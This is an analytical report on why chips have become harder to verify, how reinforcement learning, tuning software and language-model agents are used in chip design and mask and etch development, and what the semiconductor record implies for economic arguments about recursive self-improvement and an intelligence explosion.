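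There is good evidence that chips have become harder to verify in ways that gate counts don't measure. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail even though each block is correct and the software boots correctly in emulation. The fault appears only when hardware, software and power management interact under real conditions. This is consistent with the growth in the number of pairs of blocks and with participants' reports of firmware problems.

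Siemens EDA reports that 97% of chip projects in its 2026 survey included at least one embedded processor, compared with 72% in 2016 and 68% in 2020. Such a large jump after years without an increase suggests that the survey covered different kinds of projects because of its new recruitment method, in addition to any change in the chips themselves. Siemens EDA says that people working on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators were especially well represented in 2026.

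Carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips now design their own. In Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster writes that the decline in first-silicon success is especially pronounced among them. They hire good engineers, but they know less than established companies about which rare situations cause trouble, and many underestimate verification at the start. Software companies are also used to correcting mistakes after a product's release.

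If established companies still succeeded 30% of the time and newcomers never did, newcomers would have to make up 52% of participants to bring the average down to 14.4%, and 83% to bring it down to 5%. It is hard to believe that newcomers made up 83% of the 2026 sample, let alone that none of them succeeded, so established companies must be reporting more respins too. Intel, for example, had made 12 versions of its Sapphire Rapids server processor by mid-2022, before the sharpest decline. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to poor verification.

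FPGA projects provide a partial check because their designers can correct a circuit without paying for masks, so they have no respins to plan. The share reporting that serious bugs had reached production rose from 78% in 2016 to 83% in 2020 and 98% in 2026. The 2026 figure comes from the new kind of sample, but the 2016 and 2020 figures do not. The earlier rise suggests that verification was falling behind what the designs required even before the current rush to build AI chips.

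Verification's share of the schedule has not grown, however. It accounted for 55–56% of project time in the surveys from 2012 to 2016 and 49% in 2026, though the change in sampling means this does not prove a fall. If companies were doing everything they could to make the first version work, the share would probably have risen as success became rarer. They may be accepting more risk instead.

The speed of the latest decline is also evidence against falling productivity as the main explanation. Design software did not get worse between 2024 and 2026. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants in the latest survey use AI in verification beyond the trial stage, although only 9.0% use it broadly. Systems could have become more complicated, and companies less experienced and more willing to pay for respins, faster than the tools changed.

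There may still be a real shortage in verification. The decline from 32% to 24% happened before the sampling changed, and new companies and planned respins may account for only part of it. Showing that productivity per engineer is falling would require evidence that larger teams are finishing fewer or simpler chips. The six headline findings of the 2026 survey include neither team size nor output. TSMC's fourfold increase in tape-outs suggests more output, though some of those tape-outs may be second attempts at the same chip.

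## Machine learning and AI agents in chip design and process development

Chip designers now use AI in three main ways. Reinforcement learning arranges the large blocks on a chip, tuning programs choose the settings of conventional design software, and agents based on language models write RTL, run the design tools and fix the errors they report. Process engineers use related methods to compute masks and adjust manufacturing steps. Many of these programs do a single task far faster than people can. Whether they raise design productivity depends on how much of an engineer's time that task used to take, and very few studies measure this.

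### What a faster step is worth

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the whole. For engineers' work, his argument gives

effort saved = step's share of the work × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

If a step takes 20% of the work and becomes ten times faster, the saving is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%.

| Step's share of the work | Speed-up of the step | Total effort saved | Rise in output per engineer |
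|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100× | 5% | 1.05× |
| 20% | 10× | 18% | 1.22× |
| 20% | instant | 20% | 1.25× |
| 60% | 2× | 30% | 1.43× |
| 60% | 10× | 54% | 2.2× |
| 95% | 10× | 86% | 6.9× |

Zang and colleagues estimate that verification takes 60% of the design cycle. If so, doubling its speed would cut the cycle by 30%, more than eliminating a step that takes 20%.

The useful measure is therefore total engineer time from specification to working chip. It includes the hours people spend preparing inputs for an AI program, checking its output and fixing its mistakes. Elapsed time is a weaker measure because a company can also finish sooner by hiring more people.

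### How reinforcement learning places large blocks

A section of a chip can contain hundreds of large blocks, mostly memory arrays, among millions of small cells. Engineers call the large blocks macros. A badly placed macro forces thousands of wires to go around it, so engineers have often spent weeks positioning macros by hand. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described a way to automate this in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (2021), published in *Nature*. Google later named the method AlphaChip. It works as follows:

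1. The program divides the empty area into a grid and takes the macros one at a time, starting with the largest.
2. A neural network receives the list of connections, the positions of the macros already on the grid, and the next macro. It outputs a probability for each free square.
3. The program picks a square according to these probabilities and moves on to the next macro.
4. When all the macros are in position, a conventional method that treats wires as springs places the small cells in clusters.
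5. The program scores the result. Long wires, crowded wiring and tightly packed cells all lower the score.
6. A training procedure adjusts the network so that choices leading to better scores than expected become more likely.

Suppose the network predicts a score of −1.50 for a layout and the finished layout scores −1.38. The training procedure then makes the choices behind that layout a little more likely. If the layout scores −1.70, it makes them less likely. This procedure doesn't require a correct answer to train on, so it can be used even though nobody knows the best placement.

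Google also trained the network on older chip sections before giving it a new one. This pre-training is meant to let the network reuse what it learned from earlier chips, whereas simulated annealing starts from scratch each time.

The score in step 5 is only a quick estimate of what engineers care about, such as whether signals arrive on time and how much power the chip uses. Engineers find these out only after the later steps of the design flow.

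### The dispute over AlphaChip

The 2021 paper reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts in power, speed and area. The comparison used sections of Google's AI chip, the TPU, and outsiders could not repeat it because the TPU designs are trade secrets.

The first challenge came from a team at Google led by Satrajit Chatterjee, whose paper *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement* (2022) found that simulated annealing did better than the new method. Google declined to publish the paper, saying it did not meet the company's standards, but copies leaked.

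Andrew Kahng, the former co-chair of the roadmap's design group, welcomed Google's result in a commentary in *Nature*. His group at the University of California, San Diego then tried to reproduce it. Google had released code called Circuit Training in 2022, but some parts came only as a compiled program that outsiders could not inspect. Kahng's group rebuilt those parts and tested the method on public designs in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Simulated annealing usually scored better than Google's method, and a commercial program from Cadence generally produced shorter wires. The group also found that the score poorly predicted a finished layout's timing and power.

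Kahng's group also raised a problem with Circuit Training's inputs. A commercial tool had already given every cell a rough position, and Circuit Training used these positions to group the cells. When Kahng's group removed the positions, the wires became up to about 10% longer. Kahng withdrew his commentary in 2023, and *Nature* attached a note to the original paper while it looked into the concerns.

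Igor Markov, a specialist in placement software, went further in *The False Dawn* (2023), arguing that the paper left out too much to be reproducible and that the method performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

*Nature* ended its review without retracting the paper and published an addendum in September 2024. Google released a pre-trained version of the network at the same time and reported that its engineers had used AlphaChip layouts in three generations of TPU, for 10 sections in the first, 15 in the second and 25 in the third. Wires in the third were 6.2% shorter than in the human experts' layouts.

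Two months later Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied to the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected that Kahng's group had skipped pre-training, which was central to the method, used a twentieth as many processes to generate training experience and half as many graphics processors, and stopped before the network finished learning. They also objected that the group's test designs used 45 nm and 12 nm manufacturing processes, much older than the TPU's. Google's team reported that leaving out the starting positions made no difference in its own tests.

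The objection about pre-training is good, because a method meant to learn from earlier chips should be allowed to do so in a test. But it does not establish Google's broader claim. The TPU results compare AlphaChip mainly with Google's own engineers, and do not show how the best commercial program or a well-tuned annealer would have done on the same sections with the same amount of computing.

By 2026, AlphaChip was clearly producing layouts good enough to manufacture, but it had not been proven to beat the best conventional methods. Zang and colleagues accept that it has contributed to industrial tape-outs. Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation*, credit reinforcement learning with "some success" in placing macros, but warn that learned models often fail to adapt to new designs or nodes. Investors are more enthusiastic. Ricursive,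 a start-up founded by the AlphaChip team, reached a valuation of $4 billion after its first large funding round, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field.

Neither side measured total engineer time. If placing macros takes 5% of a project's effort, a program that does it instantly saves 5%. Shorter wires can also avoid later rounds of repair or improve the chip, but Google has not published how many engineer-hours its TPU teams saved.

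### Tuning the settings of design software

Conventional placement and routing programs have many settings, such as how densely to pack cells and how much effort to spend on improving timing. Ten settings with four values each give over a million combinations. If one run takes six hours, trying them all one after another would take about 720 years.

A tuning program begins with a few dozen runs with varied settings. It uses the results to build a statistical model that predicts the outcome of untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then chooses the next run, adds the result to the model and repeats.

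The program chooses what to try next using both the model's prediction and its uncertainty. Suppose the best layout so far uses 94 milliwatts. The model predicts 95 milliwatts for one untried combination, give or take 1, and 97 for another, give or take 6. The second has a worse prediction but a much better chance of a large improvement, so the program tries it. This method is called Bayesian optimisation. Some products use reinforcement learning instead, but the loop is similar.

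Synopsys introduced a commercial product of this kind, DSO.ai, in 2020, and Cadence followed with Cerebrus in 2021. In early 2023, Synopsys announced that customers had taped out 100 chips with DSO.ai. That number shows that chip companies trust the tool, but it doesn't measure how much work they saved. The tool saves engineers the time they used to spend adjusting settings by hand, but writing and verifying the RTL takes as long as before.

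Part of the gain is also luck, because a program that keeps the best of hundreds of runs benefits from random variation in layout quality. The improvement is real for that layout, but it may vanish when an engineer changes the design and reruns the same settings.

### Agents that write, test and repair circuits

In an agent, a language model chooses an action, a conventional tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. For chip design, the model writes RTL code and test programs. A compiler checks the syntax, a simulator checks the behaviour, and synthesis and layout tools check the circuit's speed and size. Each failure produces an error message or a record of signals that the model can use in its next attempt.

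Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe one repair in *Design Conductor*. Their company, Verkor, built an agent that designed a small processor from a 219-word specification. The agent ran a test program on its design and on Spike, an existing simulator for the same type of processor. On the third register write, Spike wrote to register 2, but the new design wrote to register 5.

The agent converted the recorded signals into a table and wrote a short program to find where the two runs diverged. They diverged just after the processor jumped to another part of the test program. Processors fetch the next instructions before they finish working out a jump, so they have to discard the ones that the jump skips. This design failed to discard them, and one of them wrote to register 5. The agent could then correct the RTL and run the test again.

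Much of what agents can do comes from the repair loop. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested its own agent with different parts switched on and off. On three sets of test problems, repair raised the success rate more than either of the other two parts did alone. With all three parts, success on a set of analog problems rose from 20% to 50%.

But the loop can correct only the faults that its tests reveal. Wang and colleagues had their agent write formal checks for 83 real designs, and the checks detected 18.3% of the deliberately inserted faults, compared with 10.2% for the language model alone. Verkor's processor could be checked against Spike, an independent source of correct answers. A team designing something new often has to write that reference itself, and a mistake in the reference can hide the same mistake in the circuit.

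### The best results of 2026

| Work | Task | Result | What people supplied | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues, March | Small processor, from specification to layout | 1.48 GHz, against a target of 1.6 GHz | 219-word specification, Spike, manuals, design tools | 12 hours |
| Krishna and colleagues, May | AI accelerator, from concept to FPGA layout | 125 MHz, as requested | Short brief, research papers, software version | 80 hours; 12 times the March processor's model cost |
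| Wang and colleagues, November | Processor with memory and connections, from specification to layout | 25 MHz; passed the layout checks | Specification and tools; no help after the start | 16 planning sessions; cost not given |

None of the three designs in the table has been manufactured as a chip of its own.

Verkor compares its processor with the usual effort for a leading-edge chip, which it puts at over $400 million and 18–36 months for a team of hundreds. The comparison is misleading, because Verkor's chip is a five-stage processor, a common university exercise. Verkor estimates that the processor performs about as well as a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. Without its memory, the processor covers 2,809 square micrometres, so about 37,000 copies would fit in the area of a 105-square-millimetre phone processor. The layout also uses a research model of a 7 nm process that no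 factory runs.

Writing the 219 words took expertise. They included a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and without it the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. In another case, the agent tried to speed up a circuit by reducing the number of dependent lines of code, although the length of the code does not determine how long a signal takes to travel through the circuit. Timing reports eventually revealed such errors, but this took extra computing. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects still have to guide the agent.

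Many designs for this type of processor are freely available online, so the language models may have seen similar ones in training. Verkor's second system gives better evidence of whether an agent can design hardware without copying it. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) had the system build an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the working memory of language models. They knew of no existing TurboQuant hardware that the agent could have copied. The agent chose the architecture, wrote the RTL and its tests, and fitted the design to an FPGA. The accelerator contains 5,129 arithmetic units.

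Verkor says the new system can handle tasks 80 times larger. If that figure refers to the accelerator, the model cost per unit of size fell by more than 80%, since the total cost rose only 12-fold. But many of the accelerator's arithmetic units are presumably copies, so its size overstates the design work, as gate counts do.

The tests were also limited. Verkor was short of simulation servers, so it tested the complete accelerator only on text 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), although it mentions 32,000 as a more demanding length. In another project, an encryption circuit reached 3.2 GHz, but only in a check that assumed typical manufacturing conditions. A commercial team would also check slow chips and fast ones. Krishna and colleagues told the agent in its instructions that the FPGA version of this circuit would be too slow and that it needed to divide a particular part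 into many stages, but they credit the agent with choosing a different structure on a 7 nm process than on an FPGA.

Wang and colleagues' design is more complete as a product because it combines a processor with memory, a timer and several standard connections. Their agent worked through 12 recorded problems, including a wrong assignment in the RTL and faulty start-up code. The routing program reduced rule violations from 82,385 to zero in seven rounds.

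The speed target was easy to meet, however. At 25 MHz a signal has 40 nanoseconds to arrive, and the slowest one had nearly 24 to spare, so the same layout could run at roughly 60 MHz. Passing this timing check is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a chip with much tighter timing.

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) gives better evidence of how often agents fail than successful demonstrations do. It tested six agents on 33 tasks that run from a specification to a physical layout. Across 396 runs, 25.0% of the final digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones met the requirements. Independent programs checked the circuits' function, timing and layout, so an agent could not pass by writing weak tests for itself. Some agents found a valid design and then lost it while trying to improve it. Others failed to repair a fault after the tools had identified it.

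A success rate of 25% can still be useful if failed attempts use few resources and are easy to detect. With four independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 68% (1 − 0.75⁴). In practice, the attempts are not independent, since an agent may fail every time at a task that is too hard for it. Someone also has to write a checker that can reliably identify a successful attempt.

These results improve on those for AlphaChip and the tuning programs because they measure more than one step, but they do not compare engineer time with and without the agent. Krishna and colleagues call human review the major bottleneck. If review and setting requirements take 20% of an engineer's time and agents do everything else instantly, output per engineer rises fivefold. If that work takes twice as long because engineers are reviewing designs they did not write, the gain falls to 2.5-fold.

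Verkor predicts that teams will tape out the most complex chips in 3–6 months instead of 18–36, a sixfold acceleration. Its experiments are too small to support that forecast. But the progress from its first system, which it ran in December 2025, to its second, which uses models released in April 2026, shows how fast agents are improving.

### From demonstrations to manufactured chips

In December 2025, Zang and colleagues knew of no language-model agent that had taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without human involvement. The results published in 2026 include no clear example of one, but engineers working with language models have since produced a working advanced chip.

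OpenAI and Broadcom designed the Jalapeño chip for running language models. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from OpenAI's models. By August it was running at 1.70 GHz in OpenAI's laboratories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. In November, OpenAI said that its models had improved circuits in the manufactured chip. It also reported a processor core that its models had designed from a specification, as well as work with AMD.

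Nine months is very fast for a chip project, but the figure depends on the starting point used. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out. Huxiu gives 18–24 months as the usual length of a chip project. Nine months would be at least 50% shorter than that, and 16 months would be 11–33% shorter. The 16-month count may include recruiting and early planning that the usual figure leaves out, so a fair comparison would probably show a reduction somewhere between the two.

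Even the fair comparison would not show how much of the saving came from AI, because the chip's narrow purpose and Broadcom's long experience of making custom chips could also have reduced the work. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, found it unclear how extensively the companies had used AI. Jalapeño shows that language models can improve circuits well enough for an advanced chip, but the number of engineer-years they saved is unknown because OpenAI has not published the size of the effort.

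Software companies are now selling agents to chip designers. Synopsys has a platform with seven specialised agents, due for general release by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Cadence and Siemens EDA also have agents that write RTL, test it and find faults (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*). ChipAgents, a start-up that works with Nvidia, has raised about $134 million, including $60 million in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*).

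Research has grown just as quickly. Liu and colleagues found one published agent system for chip design from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. These counts measure research interest rather than results.

Huxiu estimates that chip design labour costs over $80 billion a year, which explains why companies will pay for modest gains. If a tool made a step that accounts for 20% of this labour ten times faster across the industry, it would save 18% of the total, or more than $14 billion a year. Huxiu considers data the main obstacle, because most real designs stay inside the companies that made them. An agent can learn from public processor designs, but few of those resemble the chips that earn the most money.

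### How many engineers use AI

The best recent evidence on everyday use is Siemens EDA's 2026 survey, in which 82.8% of the 604 participants used AI in verification beyond pilot projects but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly.

Siemens EDA defined AI broadly enough to include older machine-learning and optimisation methods, so the 82.8% figure is not the share of teams with language-model agents. A team whose simulator uses past results to choose which tests to run may count as a user even if nobody there has tried a language model.

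Participants most often used AI to find the causes of failures, write tests, and analyse which parts of a design the tests had covered. These uses are promising under Amdahl's law because verification takes so much of the total effort. The most common benefits were higher productivity and faster debugging, but these were self-reported, and the published findings include no figures for hours saved.

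The main obstacles were fitting AI into existing tools, finding good data, and trusting the results, rather than cost. Teams lose some of the time AI saves on each task if they have to copy results between tools by hand or recheck every answer.

### Computing masks

AI can also help make transistors smaller, although fewer published results cover process development than chip design. Its most established use there is in designing masks. The features on a mask are so fine that light blurs them in printing, rounding corners and shortening lines, so factories deliberately distort the masks to compensate.

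To find the right distortion, a program starts with the shape engineers want and simulates how it would print. If the end of a line comes out 6 nm short, the program extends that part of the mask and simulates again. Moving one edge also affects the light falling on its neighbours, so the program repeats this many times for billions of shapes. According to Nvidia, computing the masks for one chip can take 30 million hours of processor time or more.

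Machine learning saves time in two ways. A neural network trained on finished masks can suggest a distortion close to the right one, so the conventional program needs fewer rounds. Another network can predict the printed image without a full simulation. Chen and colleagues also describe networks that find patterns likely to print badly and predict how much focus and exposure can vary before a pattern fails.

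In 2023 Nvidia introduced cuLitho, software that runs mask calculations on graphics processors, and reported that it was about 40 times faster than existing methods. A mask that had taken two weeks to compute could be ready overnight. Most of this gain came from the new hardware and rewriting the calculations. Nvidia reported in 2024 that adding generative AI doubled cuLitho's speed.

Amdahl's law applies here too. If a factory spends two weeks computing a new mask and ten weeks making the mask, printing test wafers and measuring them, cutting the two weeks to one night shortens the whole cycle by about 16%. The larger benefit of faster computing may be that it lets engineers use curved mask shapes, which print better but used to take too long to calculate.

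### Tuning an etch process

Etching removes material from a wafer with an electrically charged gas, or plasma. Engineers choose the pressure, electrical power, temperature and flow of each gas. These settings affect each other, and a recipe that makes a hole deep enough may also make it too wide. Process engineers have traditionally found good recipes through experience and trial and error.

Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, compared people with algorithms in *Human–Machine Collaboration for Improving Semiconductor Process Development* (*Nature*, 2023). They built a computer simulation of etching a deep, narrow hole, with 11 settings to choose. Each simulated experiment had a price meant to reflect the cost of wafers, measurements and machine time. The winner was the person or algorithm that met all the targets for the hole's depth and shape at the lowest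 total cost.

The best human, a senior engineer, reached the target for $105,000. Algorithms that used Bayesian optimisation and started without guidance beat that result in fewer than 5% of their attempts. They spent too much exploring settings that an experienced engineer would have ruled out at once.

Engineers quickly got close to the target but lost their advantage near the end, when they needed many small adjustments because improving one dimension of the hole made another worse. The cheapest approach, at about $52,000, was for the senior engineer to start and an algorithm to finish. The algorithm had too little information to work from if it took over too early, but handing over late left little money to save.

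The study halved the cost of experiments for one step, and an advanced process has around a thousand. It did not measure engineers' total time. If tuning recipes accounted for 30% of the cost of developing a node, halving that cost at every step would cut the total by 15%. The experiment was also a simulation, in which every measurement was available at once and the machine behaved the same way each time.

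### What still takes physical experiments

Chip designers can check most of their work on a computer, so an agent can repeat the design loop hundreds of times in a few days. Process engineers have to test theirs on real wafers, because no simulation predicts accurately enough how a plasma or a new material will behave. For each test, someone has to process a wafer, cut or scan it, and measure structures a few nanometres across.

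A wafer takes roughly three months to pass through all the steps of an advanced process. Engineers can test one or a few steps separately in much less time, but some faults appear only in finished transistors. If processing takes 13 weeks and analysis takes two, a team can complete about three and a half rounds a year. AI that made the analysis instant would raise this to four. Running more wafers in parallel gives more data per round, but the team still has to wait for a round to finish before building on its results.

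Reliability tests take a minimum amount of time that faster computers do not shorten. Engineers run chips hot and at high voltage to make them age faster, often for 1,000 hours, or nearly six weeks.

The data from each wafer is also expensive and incomplete. Some measurements destroy the sample, and two machines of the same model can give slightly different results with the same recipe. Chen and colleagues list scarce data and poor transfer to new nodes among the main obstacles to AI in this field. The problem is worst at the start of a new node, when engineers most need predictions and have the fewest wafers to learn from. Experience with the previous node helps less when the transistor has a new shape or material, as in the move from fins to stacked sheets.

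## What the record implies for arguments about accelerating growth

AI programs now do part of the work of designing chips and a smaller part of the work of shrinking transistors. If they did all of it, computers would be doing the research that makes computers better. Some writers expect that progress would then accelerate without limit. Both these writers and their critics cite Moore's law as evidence.

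### When computers do the research

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI research, made the main argument for accelerating growth in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, stated it more briefly in 1996. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) calls it the most compelling argument for a singularity, by which he means infinite change in finite time.

Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI programs as good as human researchers take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so they complete the next two years of research in one. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), so speed would pass any finite level before four years had passed.

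Hutter doesn't expect speed to become infinite, because the laws of physics probably rule that out. But he thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that approaching them would reasonably approximate a rise to infinity. He also notes that, if the argument is right, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, through an enormous speed-up instead of the slowdown people usually expect.

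### Using computers or running on them

Engineers have designed each generation of chips on computers built from earlier ones, yet the doublings never came faster. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about such feedback in late 2008, in an exchange later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, or had computers from 2018 sealed so that they could not learn how they worked. He guessed that a doubling would take 19 months in the first case and 17 in the second, instead of 18. He thought the feedback from faster chips to chip design was weak, because computing power was not what held the engineers back and Intel probably spent little on it compared with salaries and factories.

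Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers, along with the rest of the economy, ran as software on the chips they produced. After six doublings in chip speed, everyone would run 64 times faster, and progress would speed up by the same factor. If *y* is the research time that the engineers experience and computing speed is e^*y*, then d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, because their time passes at the speed of their computers. The solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), becomes infinite at the finite time *C*. He called the scenario unrealistic and meant it only to show how much a strong feedback loop differs from a weak one.

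Hanson replied that two things can help each other grow without growth accelerating. He found the model "extremely stark" because it left out what even simple models of economic growth include. Yudkowsky accepted that a feedback loop with poor enough returns would slow down, but he thought Hanson was defining feedback more loosely than he did.

A former Intel employee who joined the discussion thought computing mattered much more than Yudkowsky's guess implied. He estimated that chip design time would shrink roughly in proportion to increases in computing power, but assumed no effect on process development, where much of the work was physical experiment. He added that design cycles had stayed about the same length because chips had become hundreds of times more complex, which had offset the gains from faster computers.

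None of them had figures for research effort, which Bloom and colleagues published nine years later. Those figures show that the industry had to keep enlarging its research team, so two years of research by a fixed team would not have kept producing a doubling. This is a problem for the short form of Solomonoff's argument, but not for Yudkowsky's imagined economy, where hiring and investment speed up along with everything else.

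### Thorstad's reply and Chalmers's premise

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) bases one of his main objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* on this record, citing the 18-fold fall in research productivity as a prime example of ideas becoming harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and those left are deeper and warier. A better angler would still be fishing a depleted pond, so AI researchers would face the same decline as human ones.

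He disputes a premise that another philosopher, David Chalmers, stated in 2010. Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system that is 10% more intelligent can always design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains never shrink from one generation to the next. In support, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important.

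Thorstad answers that the example comes from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show that the gains would continue. Thorstad also objects to equating intelligence with the ability to design things, arguing that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

He also objects to treating computing power as a stand-in for intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold rise. Few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If research ability grows much more slowly than transistor counts, each doubling of transistors yields less than double the research.

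Ideas became harder to find, but transistor density also rose enormously. The fishing objection depends on how fast the difficulty grew relative to density, and Thorstad does not make that comparison.

### How quickly the ideas became harder

Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is transistor density, *S* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the work gets harder as density rises.

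Over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, the growth rate stayed roughly constant. The rise in *S*^λ must therefore have cancelled the fall in *A*^(−β):

λ × growth of *S* = β × growth of *A*

λ ÷ β = growth of *A* ÷ growth of *S*

In their baseline, transistor counts grow 35% a year and research effort grows 6.8%, a ratio of about 5, so the industry had to double its research effort once for every five doublings of output. The ratio is about 7 with their narrow measure of effort and about 2.6 with Intel's research alone. They measured output as transistors per chip, which grew faster than transistor density.

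Suppose that computers replace the researchers, so that research effort rises in proportion to density. Five doublings of density then bring five doublings of effort, when one would have been enough to keep density growing at the same rate. Substituting *A* for *S* in the equation gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ − β), which rises with density whenever the ratio λ/β is above 1.

Ideas do get harder to find, but growth would still accelerate if computing could fully replace researchers, as Thorstad's opponents assume. On that assumption, the figures he cites against a singularity are evidence for one. His objection to Chalmers's single example is also weaker here, because the record covers more than 21 doublings.

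The next table shows how much the rising difficulty would slow the process Solomonoff described, assuming full replacement and a first doubling that takes two years.

| Assumption | λ ÷ β | λ | Second doubling | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research never gets harder | no limit | 1 | 12 months | 4.0 years |
| Narrow measure | 7.3 | 1 | 13 months | 4.4 years |
| Baseline | 5.1 | 1 | 14 months | 4.7 years |
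| Intel alone | 2.6 | 1 | 16 months | 5.8 years |
| Baseline, much duplicated work | 5.1 | 0.4 | 19 months | 10 years |
| Difficulty keeps up with density | 1 | 1 | 24 months | growth never accelerates |

The baseline adds only eight months to Solomonoff's four years. Duplicated work has a much larger effect and is the more likely case. Adding a second researcher can lead to duplicated work, while doubling one researcher's thinking speed does not. Since clock rates levelled off in the mid-2000s, extra transistors have mostly let computers do more things at once, which would provide more AI researchers rather than faster ones. The λ of 0.4 is the central estimate for hardware research in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation.

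*GATE* also reports a separate estimate of the ratio by Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth. He obtained about 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, from data on graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. It is encouraging that his estimate agrees with the baseline, because he used different data and a later period. But the model allows β to be ten times higher or lower than its central value. At the high end, with λ unchanged, the ratio would be about 0.5, and replacing every researcher would not make growth accelerate.

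Accounting for the help engineers already received from software also lowers the ratio. If better tools made each researcher ten times as productive between 1971 and 2014, the ratio falls from 5 to 2.9. To bring it down to 1, tools would have had to make each researcher nearly 200,000 times as productive. Rising difficulty alone is therefore a weak reason to dismiss acceleration in chips. Whether progress accelerates depends more on whether the other assumptions hold.

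### If people remain necessary

Suppose that research needs both people and computing:

*S* = people^(1 − α) × computing^α

The exponent α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the work depends on computing. If computing grows in proportion to density and the number of people stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(αλ − β). Growth accelerates only if α is larger than β ÷ λ, which is about 0.19 in the baseline (6.8 ÷ 35).

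| α | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before (λ = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 (people only) | 14% longer |
| 0.1 | 7% longer |
| 0.19 | the same |
| 0.5 | 19% shorter |
| 1 (computing only) | 43% shorter |

Whether a chip company passes the threshold of 0.19 depends on how we estimate α, the exponent on computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of its budget a cost-minimising company spends on each input equals that input's exponent. By this rule, a chip company that spent a fifth of its research budget on computing would have an α of 0.2, already past the threshold. Yudkowsky's guess implies a much smaller α. Ten years of progress increases computing about a hundredfold, and if that speeds up research by only 6%, α is roughly 0.01.

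The true threshold is higher than 0.19 because the record already includes whatever computers contributed, so a company would have to raise α by 0.19 above its historical value. Chipmakers never saw an acceleration because α, whatever its value, was too small to keep density growing at a steady rate without more people.

The formula may also overstate the effect of computing, because it assumes that more computing can make up for any shortage of people, which may not be true for some tasks. If the need for human review limits the rise in output per person to fivefold, density would grow faster for a while. But the work would keep getting harder, and at the baseline rate about 12 doublings of density would use up the whole gain. After that, a fixed number of people would make slower progress than before AI arrived.

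Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, applies the reasoning of Amdahl's law to self-improving AI and argues that the steps nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole process. A defender of acceleration can answer that AI keeps taking over tasks that once needed people, so those steps may shrink too. The recent results on agents give that answer some support in chip design, but much less evidence has been published on process development.

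### Experiments and factories

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. Suppose that 18 months of a two-year doubling go into work that speeds up with computing, and six months go into experiments that engineers must do one after another. Even if research never gets harder, the doublings take 24 months, then 15, then 10.5, then about 8, and never less than six, so growth levels off at about four times its original speed.

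A wafer takes about three months to process, so a doubling that requires four full rounds of processing in sequence takes at least a year. Bringing a node from development to high-volume production takes several years. New nodes can arrive more often than that because chipmakers can start one before finishing the last. But AI systems that do research cannot run on chips that haven't been made yet, so each improvement benefits them only years later.

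The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this delay, which he calls the generation time, is pivotal to any intelligence explosion and that earlier models neglected it. Infinite growth in finite time would take infinitely many trips around the loop, which is impossible if every trip lasts at least a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential if, for example, density doubled on the first trip, quadrupled on the second and rose eightfold on the third. Ord thinks that such accelerating but finite growth deserves more attention, and that a true singularity is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest.

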